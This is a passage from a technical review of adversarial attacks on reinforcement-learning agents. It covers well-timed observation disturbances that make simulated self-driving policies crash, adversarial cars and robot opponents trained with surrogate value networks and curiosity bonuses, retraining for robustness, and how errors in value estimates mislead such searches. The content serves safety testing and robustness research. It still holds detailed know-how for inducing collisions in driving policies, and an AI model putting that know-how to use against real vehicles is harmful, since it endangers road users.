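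In this design, a value function helps train the adversary, but the trained switch does not use it. An adversary trained with PPO has its own critic. Because the adversary's reward is the negative of the target's, the critic estimates the negative of the target's value under attack. The target's value under attack is the second value needed to calculate exposure, but here the critic's estimates are used only to judge whether disturbing a given step turned out better or worse than expected.

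### Learned timing against driving policies

Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, applied a learned switch to policies that turn left across traffic at an intersection without traffic lights. They used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with episodes of at most 30 steps. The target policy observes the car's speed and heading and the six nearest vehicles, and it controls only acceleration.

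They changed the antagonist design in three ways. The adversary also observes how many disturbances it has left and which action the target is about to take. Training episodes end as soon as the adversary has used up its disturbances, which keeps long stretches without attacks out of the training data. The adversary's reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The target's reward is its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 for a collision, so an adversary trained on the negative of that reward might learn to slow the car down instead of making it crash.

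The table shows the share of 100 test episodes that ended in a collision, with the average number of disturbances per episode in parentheses. SAC and TD3 are general-purpose training algorithms like PPO, and FNI-RL is a method designed for safer driving. "Every step" is a trained adversary with no limit on disturbances, and "random" tries to induce a randomly chosen action at each step.

| Driver | No attack | Learned timing | Every step | Random |
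|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 96% (2.5) | 98% (17.4) | 46% (25.8) |
| SAC | 0% | 88% (2.7) | 94% (20.1) | 47% (24.6) |
| TD3 | 20% | 94% (2.0) | 100% (17.4) | 76% (22.2) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 94% (2.8) | 100% (16.7) | 49% (23.9) |

Two or three well-chosen disturbances caused far more collisions than more than twenty random ones. Disturbing every step caused slightly more collisions still, but used six to nine times as many disturbances as the learned switch. Fan and colleagues report an average gain of 160% over the unlimited adversary in "attack efficiency", which they define as the collision rate multiplied by exp(−0.05 × number of disturbances). By this definition, an attack that uses fewer disturbances scores higher at the same collision rate.

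The cap on disturbances had little effect. Against the FNI-RL driver, adversaries with caps between 5 and 10 caused collisions in 86% to 94% of episodes and used about three disturbances whatever the cap. Traffic density mattered more, since even a well-timed disturbance can only cause a crash if there is another car to hit. Across the four drivers and two ways of computing the disturbance, collision rates were 64% to 84% in sparser traffic and 88% to 98% in denser traffic.

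Fan and colleagues describe the attack as black-box. The adversary chooses when to interfere using only the target's observations and actions, but the methods Fan and colleagues use to compute the disturbances need gradients from the target's network or a copy of it.

#### Guidance from earlier attacks

A strict cap makes training unstable, because an adversary that can act only a few times per episode has few chances to learn what works. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, addressed this by reusing successful attacks from adversaries of the 2024 type. They trained an "expert" network to imitate those attacks, then penalised a new adversary for departing from the expert's choices, with a penalty that shrinks as the new adversary improves. They tested this on the left turn and a merge from an on-ramp, with at most four disturbances per episode and five training runs per setting.

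| Driver | Left turn, unguided | Left turn, guided | Merge, unguided | Merge, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.7% | 63.7% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| SAC | 72.3% | 81.2% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| TD3 | 39.2% | 80.5% | 65.5% | 56.0% |

Without an attack, these drivers collided in at most 2% of episodes. Guidance raised the average collision rate over the six settings from 64% to 72%, but about four fifths of that increase came from the TD3 driver's left turn. Against the same driver in the merge, the guided adversary did worse than the unguided one.

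The measured collision rate can also depend heavily on the training run. For the TD3 driver's left turn, its standard deviation across runs was 22.9 percentage points with unguided adversaries, compared with 0.6 with guided ones.

Testing can also take a lot of effort even when there are few disturbances per episode. Fan and colleagues trained the drivers for 14,000 steps each and the adversaries for 512,000, whereas Gleave and colleagues' robot adversaries needed far less training than their targets. A threshold on V or on the policy's preferences needs no adversary training, so it could still be the better choice for a quick first search. Neither *Less is More* nor *Sharpening the Spear* compares its learned switch with such a threshold on the same drivers, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

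In both designs, the adversary's critic estimates the discounted chance of causing a collision and, as in the antagonist attack, serves only for training.

#### Disturbing every step

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the adversary no longer chooses when to interfere. It can disturb every step of the same left turn, with only the size of each disturbance limited, by ε. It learns which action to induce at each step and is again rewarded only for collisions. The method is called general-sum because the adversary's reward is not the negative of the driver's. Its purpose is to make the driver more robust by training it against this adversary.

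With ε = 0.05, the adversary caused collisions in 99.0% of episodes for a PPO driver and 93.5% for a SAC driver. The driver trained by the new method collided in 12.8% of episodes under attack and in none without disturbances. The best competing robust driver collided in 31.8% of episodes under attack.

At the smaller limit of ε = 0.03, the new driver's collision rate was higher, at 25.5%, and the competing robust driver's rose to 42.8%. An adversary limited to 0.05 can also use any disturbance allowed at 0.03, so the best possible adversary would do at least as well at the larger limit. The attack at 0.05 therefore fell short of the worst case, and a stronger adversary could raise the collision rate above 12.8%.

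The adversary learns action values that estimate how likely an action is to end in a collision. While the driver trains, a constraint keeps the average of these estimates low for the actions it would choose from undisturbed observations. This steers the driver away from risky actions, but the estimates play no part in choosing when to attack.

In one episode that Fan and colleagues plotted, all the drivers except the new one collided at around steps 15 to 20, while crossing the intersection. Several disturbed steps came before each collision, and small changes in acceleration built up until the car could no longer avoid it. In such cases there may be no single critical moment to find.

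The example also shows that a high-value trigger could work badly with this reward. A car at full speed earns 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 and no collision, the value of its state is 26.0 at the start of a 30-step episode and 9.6 with ten steps left. A trigger set at 20 would fire only during the first eight steps, before the car reached the intersection.

### Selecting inputs and selecting states

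Two methods from 2025 learn to concentrate an attack on what they call critical, but they apply that word to different things. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced STAR, which attacks simulated four-legged robots. A learned mask determines which parts of the observation, such as particular joint angles, receive the larger disturbances. The adversary disturbs the robot throughout the episode, so STAR does not address when to interfere.

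In STAR, Zhang and colleagues define a successful attack by how much it lowers the target's value, which is the target's exposure to that particular adversary. A network learns the value under attack and supplies the advantage estimates that train the mask, which then makes the selection. STAR reduced the two robots' rewards by 33.9% and 45.4%, compared with 28.4% and 38.2% for the next best method. The competing methods were standard gradient attacks and random noise, so these results don't measure the benefit of good timing.

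*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents ARCS, a method that does choose when to interfere. It treats a state as critical if replacing the target's action there with a random one causes a large drop in the target's overall performance. Grushin and colleagues measured almost the same quantity by rerunning episodes many times, whereas ARCS trains a selector to mark each state as critical or not. The selector is trained to minimise the target's return while keeping the number of replaced actions between two limits. Advantage estimates guide this training, so here too a value function helps train the selector but does not choose the states itself.

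The adversary in ARCS is another agent in the same environment, such as the opponent in a simulated sumo match. It first trains on a reward function that a language model has written and revised over several rounds. Fine-tuning then adds a reward that is paid only when the target's next state is critical:

R_ft = (ΔA − ΔO) × (1 − m)

ΔA is the estimated change in the target's next action, ΔO is the predicted change in what the target observes, and m is the selector's output, which is 0 in critical states and 1 elsewhere. The adversary therefore earns the most reward when a small change to the target's observation causes a large change in the target's action in a critical state, where a wrong action has serious consequences.

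Jiang and colleagues report that their method succeeds more often than earlier methods of training adversarial agents. The comparison uses the complete method, including the rewards from the language model, so the improvement can't be credited to the fine-tuning on critical states alone. Finding those states requires overriding the target's actions, which a tester with a simulator can do but an outside attacker usually can't. Once trained, the adversary no longer needs that control and affects the target only through its own movements.

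## Steering an adversarial vehicle with an estimate of the target's value

An adversary that drives another car acts at every step and has to learn which manoeuvres harm the target. An estimate of the target's value can help, because if it falls after a manoeuvre, the target is probably worse off, even if a collision is still several seconds away.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, trained adversaries to maximise their own value minus the target's. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, added a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching states unlike those the adversary has already seen. Cai and colleagues applied both ideas to driving in VCAT, which they described in a 2024 preprint. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) presented a revised version, *Vulnerability-aware and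 Curiosity-driven Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Policy for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, with the same method and main experiment. In that experiment, the value term alone hardly changed the crash rate, but adding the curiosity bonus more than tripled it at every intersection.

### Subtracting the target's value

The adversaries of Gleave and colleagues maximised only their own reward. That is enough when every gain for the adversary is an equal loss for the target, but Guo and colleagues point out that most two-player games don't work this way. Designers often give both players the same reward for a draw, or add small rewards along the way for things like collecting resources. An adversary can then increase its own return without hurting the target. The new objective was to

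maximise U_ν(s) − V_ν(s)

where U_ν(s) is the expected return from state s of an adversary with policy ν, and V_ν(s) is, as before, the target's value against that adversary.

The change mattered most in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player builds an economy and an army. The new adversary won 98% of its games, compared with 31% for one trained by plain PPO. An adversary in StarCraft earns much of its reward from actions that have little effect on its opponent's reward, so plain PPO gave it little incentive to harm its opponent.

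*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) compared the two objectives in four contests between simulated robots, with 1,000 games for each result. The agent trained on the value difference won 80% of penalty shoot-outs, compared with 48% for plain PPO. It also won more often in the game with the runner and the blocker (68% vs. 56%) and in sumo between humanoids (36% vs. 22%). In sumo between four-legged robots it won only 2% of games, compared with 10% for plain PPO, but it drew far more often and so avoided defeat in 81% of games instead of 41%.

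Guo and colleagues had already traced these draws to a rule of the game. A player who falls out of the arena without touching the opponent gets a draw, and the adversary they trained learned to jump to the ground. This lowers the target's return without exposing any mistake in its play. An adversarial car could do much the same by stopping across the target's lane until time runs out.

### Fitting the surrogate value network

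A tester with black-box access has no critic to read, and a critic trained in ordinary traffic would not give V_ν anyway. Guo and colleagues showed that the tester can learn V_ν from outside. Because the target's policy is fixed, its expected return from a state depends only on how the adversary behaves. A second network can therefore take the state as input and learn the target's value from recorded encounters. This is the surrogate value network. TD learning adjusts it to reduce the average of

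[r̂ + γV_ν(s′) − V_ν(s)]²

where r̂ is the target's reward for the step.

The tester still needs to know that reward. Guo and colleagues and Gong and colleagues assume that the adversary knows it, which is reasonable in a game with public rules. A carmaker has no reason to publish the reward it used in training, so Cai and colleagues substitute a guess, the estimated reward:

r̂ = λ₁r_goal − λ₂r_acc − λ₃r_col

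The three terms represent reaching the destination, acceleration and collision. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set their relative importance, but neither version of the work gives their values. A guessed reward like this can have the wrong terms as well as the wrong weights. If the target's makers rewarded speed and ignored comfort, the surrogate would still assign lower values to situations that require hard braking, and the adversary would earn reward for causing the target to brake hard.

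### One update

Say the surrogate gives the target a value of 6 in state s, on the approach to an intersection. The adversary accelerates, the target's estimated reward for that step is 0, and the surrogate gives the next state a value of 2. With VCAT's discount factor of 0.95, the target's advantage is

0 + 0.95 × 2 − 6 = −4.1

The objective subtracts this number, so the adversary receives 4.1 for accelerating even though no collision has happened yet, and training makes accelerating in s more probable.

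The value of 6 estimates the target's expected return against the current adversary, so it changes as the adversary learns. Once the adversary regularly accelerates in s, the surrogate's estimate for s falls towards 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, and the value term for that manoeuvre falls towards 1.9 − 1.9 = 0. The value term therefore rewards the adversary only for doing more damage than it already does.

The surrogate approximates the target's value in random traffic early in training, when the adversary drives more or less at random, and the target's value under attack late in training. Subtracting a late surrogate from an early one would give a rough map of the target's exposure to this adversary, at least in states that came up often in training for both. None of the three groups reports such a map.

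If the target crashes on the following step, with an estimated reward of −10, its advantage is −10 − 2 = −12. The discounted total over both steps is −4.1 + 0.95 × (−12) = −15.5. If the surrogate had valued the middle state at 5 instead of 2, the two advantages would have been −1.25 and −15, which give the same total. An error in the middle state's value therefore moves credit from one manoeuvre to another without changing the total, while an error in the estimated reward changes the total and so affects what the adversary learns to pursue.

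### The curiosity bonus

An adversary that finds one successful trick tends to repeat it, and one that never finds any has nothing to learn from. To push their adversaries into new situations, Gong and colleagues used random network distillation, an existing exploration method. It starts with two networks that have random weights. One stays frozen. The other, the predictor, learns to reproduce the frozen network's output on the states the adversary visits. Where the adversary has been many times, the predictor is accurate. In a new kind of state it is usually wrong, and the squared error becomes the bonus:

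e = ‖ĝ(φ(s)) − g(φ(s))‖²

Here g is the frozen network, ĝ is the predictor and φ(s) is the state description that both receive. If the frozen network outputs (0.3, −0.8) for some state and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.2), the bonus is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. After many visits to that state, the predictor might output (0.29, −0.78), and the bonus would shrink to 0.0005.

φ(s) links the bonus to the target's value. Ordinary random network distillation uses the raw observation as φ(s), but Gong and colleagues use the output of the surrogate's last hidden layer, from which the surrogate calculates the target's value. Their layer has 256 units and VCAT's has 64. This layer is meant to keep the information that matters for the target's value and discard the rest. With raw positions, an adversarial car could collect bonuses by stopping at one new spot after another, far from the intersection. Those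 spots all have about the same effect on the target, so a good surrogate would represent them similarly and the bonus would soon fade.

The bonus cannot reliably lead the adversary to states that are unfamiliar to the target, although both groups describe it that way. The predictor is trained only on states the adversary has visited, not on the target's training data, so a state the target met thousands of times in training can earn a large bonus if it is new to the adversary. The hidden layer also changes while the surrogate learns, so a familiar state can look new again because its representation has changed.

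### Three advantages in one objective

The method has six networks: the adversary's policy, three value networks and the two networks that produce the bonus. The value networks estimate the adversary's own return (U), the target's return (V) and the future bonus (W). One round of training goes as follows:

1. The adversary drives against the frozen target, and the tester records the states, actions and rewards.
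2. The two random networks give the bonus e for every step.
3. The value networks give three advantages for every step:
   - A_own = r + γU(s′) − U(s)
   - A_tgt = r̂ + γV(s′) − V(s)
   - A_cur = e + γW(s′) − W(s)
4. PPO updates the adversary's policy.
5. TD learning updates the three value networks, and the predictor trains on the new states.

The last of the three advantages follows Gong and colleagues. In the line for this advantage, both versions of VCAT print the target's reward where the bonus should be. This is almost certainly a misprint, because otherwise the algorithm would compute the bonus and never use it.

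With A = A_own + λA_cur, the policy update maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − min(ρA_tgt, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A_tgt)

where ρ is again PPO's probability ratio, here for the adversary's action, and λ sets the weight of curiosity. At the start of an update ρ is 1 and the expression reduces to A_own + λA_cur − A_tgt. If the adversary's own advantage for accelerating is 0.3 and the curiosity advantage is 0.5, VCAT's λ of 0.2 gives 0.3 + 0.1 + 4.1 = 4.5. The target's value dominates in this example because its rewards are on a larger scale. Whether it did so in VCAT depends on the unpublished weights in the estimated reward.

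In the second half of the formula, the minus sign in front of the minimum undoes PPO's usual limit on the incentive for large policy changes. With A_tgt = −4.1, ε = 0.2 and ρ = 2, this half contributes 8.2, whereas a clipped gain would stop at 4.92. The objective therefore keeps rewarding larger policy changes when a drop in the target's value prompts them. Guo and colleagues proved that the difference U − V cannot fall from one update to the next, but their proof covers an idealised objective that penalises large policy changes, not this clipped one.

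### VCAT at three intersections

Cai and colleagues tested the method in highway-env on three encounters between two cars. The adversary's own reward was an indicator function, which has a fixed value when one event occurs, presumably a collision, and is zero otherwise. To see what each part of the method contributes, they ran plain PPO, PPO with the value term (λ set to 0), and the full method. The table shows the resulting crash rates, along with the rate for randomly controlled traffic.

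| Encounter | Random | Plain PPO | PPO with value term | Full VCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing without signals | 1.2% | 21.6% | 22.2% | 83.4% |
| Right turn | 1.0% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 23.8% |
| Left turn | 1.9% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 46.0% |

The value term changed the crash rate at the three encounters by 0.6, −0.1 and 1.3 percentage points, an average of 0.6. The curiosity bonus then added an average of 40 points. The effect of the value term was larger than the reported spread of the results only at the left turn, where the spread was 0.3 points. At the other two encounters, the spread was between 1.4 and 2.9 points.

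At the right turn, adversaries trained with TD3 and the related algorithm DDPG caused slightly more crashes than the full VCAT method. DDPG failed to learn a working attack at the other two encounters, so VCAT's advantage is mainly that it learned one in all three. VCAT's crash rate fell early in training before rising, which Cai and colleagues take as a sign of exploration.

Cai and colleagues also offer two weaker kinds of evidence. The first is a two-dimensional map of the target's actions, in which the actions provoked by VCAT are more spread out than those provoked by other methods. They conclude that VCAT exposes more vulnerabilities, but a wide spread only shows that the target behaved in many different ways, some of which may have been good driving. The second is a count of crashes in four categories. In the preprint, they treat a rich mix of categories as a sign of diversity. In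 the conference version, they treat similarity to the mix under random control as a sign of realism, with random control standing in for natural traffic, although people don't steer at random. The crash rates also include any collisions that no driver could have avoided.

### Why the value term added so little

Cai and colleagues blame the estimated reward. Because it differs from the reward the target was trained on, the surrogate's values contain errors, and without the bonus the adversary only concentrates on states that are weak according to the surrogate. Their explanation is plausible, but they report no measurement of the error. The natural check would be to fit a second surrogate to the target's true reward and see whether the crash rate rises.

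Even a perfect surrogate for the target's value might have added little. Bui and colleagues proved that maximising the value difference is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − r̂, the adversary's reward minus the target's. In the long run, the value term therefore has the same effect as changing the reward, and the size of that effect depends on how much the two rewards differ.

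In VCAT they may hardly differ at all. Let C be 1 if an episode ends in a collision and 0 if the target arrives, and leave out discounting and the acceleration term for the moment. The adversary's return is C, if collisions are indeed what it is rewarded for. With weights of 10 for arrival and 10 for collision, the target's return is 10(1 − C) − 10C. The difference is

C − 10(1 − C) + 10C = 21C − 10

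An adversary that maximises this objective maximises the crash rate, just as it would without the value term. The same holds in each state, because V = 10 − 20U and either value can be calculated from the other. Plain PPO already trains a critic for U.

The value term could make a difference through the parts this calculation leaves out. The acceleration term rewards the adversary for making the target brake or accelerate hard, which might guide the adversary before it has caused any collisions, or might distract it. The adversary also earns reward for obstruction when an episode ends with neither a collision nor an arrival. Such guidance should have helped most in the left turn, because the plain PPO adversary did barely better than random traffic there. The value term raised the crash rate there, but only to 3.5%.

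The rarity of collisions also limits the surrogate. At a crash rate of 1.9%, a thousand random left turns contain about 19 collisions. The surrogate has to learn to recognize danger from the same 19 as the adversary's own critic, with no separate source of information about the target's weak points. The curiosity bonus, by contrast, changes which encounters take place, and therefore how many collisions there are to learn from.

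This second explanation also fits the StarCraft result, where the two players' rewards were largely unrelated and the value difference helped a great deal. But nobody has tested it on VCAT, and it doesn't rule out the first. If a surrogate fitted to the true reward also failed to raise the crash rate, that would point to overlapping rewards, while a clear rise would support Cai and colleagues' explanation. The general-sum method of Fan and colleagues avoids the problem because its adversary gets rewarded only for collisions.

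In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against 20 target agents in simulated football and let some of them observe the target's internal state at every step. They expected the target's value to be roughly the negative of the adversary's own, and hoped that seeing it would help the adversary learn its own value function faster. Adversaries that saw the target's value estimate and action probabilities beat black-box adversaries. Those that saw the activations of the target's last hidden layer did better still, and after 5 million training steps they matched what the black-box adversaries achieved after 50 million. Adding the value and action probabilities to the activations brought no clear further gain. These results suggest that the activations used to compute a value estimate can be more useful to an adversary than the estimate itself,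 but they don't show what the value alone contributes, because adversaries that saw it always saw the action probabilities too.

### Curiosity with and without value features

Besides the value estimate, VCAT uses the surrogate's hidden layer to compute its curiosity bonus. Some of the 40-point gain might therefore come from the value network after all. A run with the curiosity bonus computed from raw states would settle this, but Cai and colleagues did not include one.

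Gong and colleagues compared three methods in five robot contests and StarCraft II. The first was the method of Guo and colleagues, the second added a curiosity bonus computed from raw observations, and the third, their own, computed the bonus from the surrogate's hidden layer instead. All three include the value difference in the objective, so the comparison isolates the effect of the bonus and its input. The table gives the adversary's win rates.

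| Game | No curiosity | Curiosity on raw observations | Curiosity on value features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shoot-out | 76% | 79% | 84% |
| Runner and blocker | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Humanoid sumo | 43% | 44% | 46% |
| Four-legged sumo | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Four-legged race | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| StarCraft II | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Gong and colleagues report that value features beat raw observations by an average of 5.8 points over the five robot games. The average over all six games is 4.8 points. The four-legged race, in which two robots start face to face and the first across the finish line wins, accounts for 17 of the 29 points of total difference. The average over the other four robot games is 3 points.

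Differences of that size are hard to distinguish from chance. Each win rate comes from 100 games for each of five training runs. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error is 4 points over 100 games and just under 2 over 500, not counting variation between training runs. The 17-point gain in the race is much harder to attribute to chance, and earlier attacks had barely worked in that game.

The comparison also doesn't show why value features help. The hidden layer of any network trained on the same game might give the bonus a better description of the state than raw joint angles do. Features from the adversary's own critic would have been a useful control. If they worked equally well, the benefit would come from using learned features in general rather than from information about the target's value.

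Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, obtained strong results without a surrogate. Their method, IMAP, rewards the adversary for reaching states far from their nearest neighbours among all the states visited so far in training. In the game with the runner and the blocker, IMAP won 83.91% of the time, compared with 59.64% for plain PPO and the 76% that Gong and colleagues had reported. The blocker learned to intercept the runner instead of collapsing on the ground. In the penalty shoot-out, IMAP won 56.96% of the time, compared with 84% for Gong and colleagues. The two groups' baselines in that game also differed widely, at 47% and 76%, so neither game gives a fair comparison of the methods.

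One of IMAP's ablations is more informative. The bonus has two parts, one for new states of the adversary and one for new states of the target. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part for the target, the win rate fell to 60%, no better than plain PPO. So in this game, the useful part of the bonus is the one for new states of the target. That part could use a surrogate value network or simply measure the target's position and movement. For two cars at an intersection, where a few positions and speeds describe the whole scene, measuring these directly may well be enough.

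Zheng and colleagues also found that, late in training, a bonus can distract the adversary from perfecting an attack it has already found. They therefore reduce the weight of the bonus whenever the attack stops improving. In a navigation task where a simulated robot had to cross four rooms, this cut the target's average score from 0.74 to 0.22 with one type of bonus. VCAT keeps the weight at 0.2 throughout, although its bonus shrinks as states become familiar.

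### Retraining the target

All three groups also used their adversaries to make the target more robust. They froze the trained adversary and kept training the target against it. Gong and colleagues measured how often the target avoided defeat before and after this retraining, against their own adversary, Guo and colleagues' adversary, and an ordinary opponent.

| Game | Gong's adversary | Guo's adversary | Ordinary opponent |
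|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shoot-out | 16% → 51% | 23% → 41% | 48% → 30% |
| Runner and blocker | 18% → 76% | 28% → 49% | 55% → 37% |
| Humanoid sumo | 58% → 75% | 57% → 56% | 67% → 41% |
| Four-legged sumo | 89% → 89% | 94% → 96% | 55% → 50% |
| Four-legged race | 70% → 72% | 97% → 96% | 58% → 59% |
| StarCraft II | 3% → 76% | 2% → 79% | 68% → 94% |

The target improved greatly against the adversary in four games, and in three of those it also improved against the other group's adversary. But in the three humanoid games it became much worse against ordinary opponents, losing 18, 18 and 26 points. A similar result for a car would make it safer around one unusual driver but less safe in everyday traffic.

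The training mix probably explains much of this loss. Guo and colleagues retrained their targets on a mixture of adversarial and normal games. Against ordinary opponents, the runner's win rate then fell only from 60% to 59%, and the humanoid sumo wrestler's rose from 75% to 81%. Gong and colleagues describe retraining against the fixed adversary and mention no such mixture.

Cai and colleagues also mixed ordinary and adversarial encounters. They retrained the driving policy against several adversaries and tested each retrained car against a different adversary. The next table combines figures from the preprint and the conference version, converted to crash rates. "Flow" is a generator that learns a probability distribution over dangerous scenarios and draws new ones from it.

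| Retrained against | Tested against | Crossing | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | VCAT | 83.6% | 23.2% | 42.9% |
| DDPG | VCAT | 91.8% | 18.0% | 28.1% |
| Flow | VCAT | 11.8% | 8.0% | 27.1% |
| DDPG | Flow | 82.0% | 16.4% | 13.7% |
| VCAT | Flow | 4.0% | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| VCAT | TD3 | 3.0% | 10.8% | 6.3% |
| VCAT | Random traffic | 2.0% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

After extra training in random traffic, the car still crashed about as often when tested against VCAT as the original car had in the ablation, where the rates were 83.4%, 23.8% and 46.0%. This is what one would expect if random traffic seldom produces the situations in which the policy fails.

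The car retrained against VCAT crashed in 0.9% to 2.7% of encounters with random traffic, compared with 1.0% to 1.9% for the original car. Retraining did not improve performance there, but it caused little or none of the decline that Gong and colleagues saw with ordinary opponents.

The right turn gives the fairest comparison of VCAT and DDPG as training partners, because DDPG worked well there. When tested against the flow generator, the car retrained against VCAT crashed 5.3% of the time and the one retrained against DDPG 16.4%. VCAT's advantage looks greatest at the crossing, where the rates were 4.0% and 82.0%, but DDPG had never learned to attack there or at the left turn, so the car could learn little from training against it. Retraining against the flow generator was also effective, and at the crossing the resulting car crashed only 11.8% of the time against VCAT. Cai and colleagues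 conclude that VCAT is the stronger attacker because this rate is higher than the 4.0% in the reverse pairing. However, the two pairings differ in both the training partner and the tester, so the gap could equally mean that VCAT is the better training partner.

Cai and colleagues retrained only against the full method, so none of these tests separates the effect of the value term from that of the curiosity bonus. More recent work on retraining has focused on which adversarial scenarios the driver practises and in what order. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) generates adversarial scenarios that remain solvable and selects among them as training proceeds. Its driver reached a set crash-rate threshold after 564,274 training steps, 40.6% fewer than with unconstrained adversarial training. A driver trained only on replayed traffic never reached the threshold.

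Neither version of VCAT tests the retrained car against a new VCAT adversary trained to beat it. Gleave and colleagues' retrained robots failed that test, and a car that avoids crashes with the flow generator and TD3 could fail it too.

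## How errors in the value estimate mislead the search

VCAT's value term barely raised the crash rate, which Cai and colleagues attributed to errors in the surrogate. Such errors can cause false alarms, where the list of flagged states includes a state from which the target policy drives well, and misses, where the list omits a state from which the policy fails. False alarms waste simulations, but misses do more harm because a tester who trusts the list never simulates the omitted states.

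The examples below again use a reward of +10 for arriving and −10 for crashing, so a value of 8 means a 10% chance of a crash and a value of 2 means a 40% chance. The tester flags every state that scores below 4, which corresponds to a crash chance above 30%.

### A wrong reward

If the tester guesses the target's reward wrongly, even a surrogate that fits the guess perfectly can rank states wrongly. Suppose the guess subtracts 1 for every step of hard braking, but the true reward has no braking penalty. From one state, the car brakes hard for eight steps and then crosses safely 95% of the time. The true value is 9, but the surrogate gives 1, which is a false alarm. Suppose instead that the guess sets the collision penalty at 2 rather than 10. A state with a 40% chance of a crash then scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 instead of 2, and the list misses it. More training data would only bring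 the surrogate closer to these wrong values.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number can disrupt training, even though in principle it leaves the order of the states unchanged. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, used PPO to train a broker in a simulated trading game whose best strategy is known exactly. When they multiplied the rewards by 100, the critic's explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its estimates account for, fell from 0.93 to 0.42. The broker also earned less in all five training runs.

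### Too few failures

The usual training loss averages the squared error over the states the policy visits. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that errors in common states therefore count for more than errors in rare ones. If a car that refuses to yield appears in one step out of 10,000, an error of 10 in that situation adds 10²/10,000 = 0.01 to the loss. An error of 0.1 in every state would add the same amount.

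If a policy is reliable, the data may contain hardly any failures. The simulated humanoid of Uesato and colleagues falls so rarely that even a new data set as large as the whole training run would contain only about three falls. Where examples are missing, the network bases its estimate on similar-looking states. The policy probably did well in most of those, so the search is likely to miss states where the policy would fail.

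Adversaries add to the problem by steering the target into unusual states. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity inside a target's policy network over 20,000 steps against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to it. Activity during games against the adversary was less likely under that model. An unusual state is a reason to distrust the value estimate, but it is weak evidence that the policy fails there. Opponents that moved at random or not at all were also unlike anything in the target's training, yet they won less than 1% of games in sumo and in the game with the runner and the blocker.

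### Flat estimates and sharp drops

A critic's estimate can also barely change when the policy's chance of success drops sharply. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this value flattening. They used PPO to train language models on mathematics problems, then cut off the models' answers at various points and had the models complete each partial answer several times. The success rate often changed sharply from one point to the next while the critic's estimate hardly changed. They found the same pattern in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid with holes in it, and the flattening was worse on larger grids.

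Part of the explanation is in the training loss. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every state in an episode has the same training target R. For estimates v₁ to v_T with mean v̄, the average squared error is

(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second term penalises any variation in the estimates within an episode. Suppose another car briefly fails to yield but the target arrives safely, so R = 10. The correct values might be 8, 2 and 8, which give a loss of 16 + 8 = 24, while a flat estimate of 6 gives only 16. Over many episodes, the crashes that follow such moments would restore the dip, because the true values still minimise the expected loss. Flattening therefore comes from limited data and imperfect training. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring states produce similar updates, which tends to pull their estimates together.

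Collisions create this kind of sharp drop. *ReBound* (2026), a study of agile driving, compares two training targets on the same data. When a collision ends the episode, the return falls almost to zero just before impact. When the target also includes rewards after the car recovers, the return falls by only about a third, and the critic represents it more accurately. A critic that flattens the drop may still identify a dangerous scenario, but it is a poor guide to when the danger begins.

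### Errors that travel backwards

TD learning fits each state's value estimate partly to the estimate for the next state, so an error in one state spreads to the states that lead to it. With a discount factor of 0.95, overrating a dangerous state by 5 raises the training target for the state before it by 4.75. If a state always leads to the dangerous state ten steps later, its estimate ends up about 3 too high.

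Small errors can also accumulate. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, show that a learned value equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of the TD errors that remain along the way. If a TD error of −0.1 remains at each of 50 steps and γ is 0.99, the first state is overrated by

0.1 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 4

An overestimate of about 4 would raise the estimate for a state with a true value of 2 to about 6 and remove it from the list of flagged states. Estimation errors cluster, so ten flagged states in a row may all stem from a single mistake.

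Fitting the network to complete returns avoids copying errors from other value estimates, but each return is a noisier target. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) proves its main result for complete returns and notes that targets built from other estimates need an additional error bound.

### An adversary that keeps learning

The same analysis describes another problem with training the policy and critic together. The values the critic has to learn change as the policy changes, so the critic lags behind. The analysis measures this lag as the squared distance between the critic's parameters and the best parameters for the current policy. A surrogate value network lags in the same way behind an adversary that is still learning.

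Suppose the adversary learns a new manoeuvre that raises the crash chance in some state from 10% to 40%, so the true value drops from 8 to 2. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the true value, then after ten updates it is still 2 + 6 × 0.9¹⁰ = 4.1, just above the threshold, and the list omits the state. For the same reason, the list may still include states that were dangerous only because of a manoeuvre the adversary no longer uses. A tester can remove this error by freezing the adversary, recording new encounters and refitting the surrogate before drawing up the list, which requires another round of simulations.

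### Selecting extreme scores

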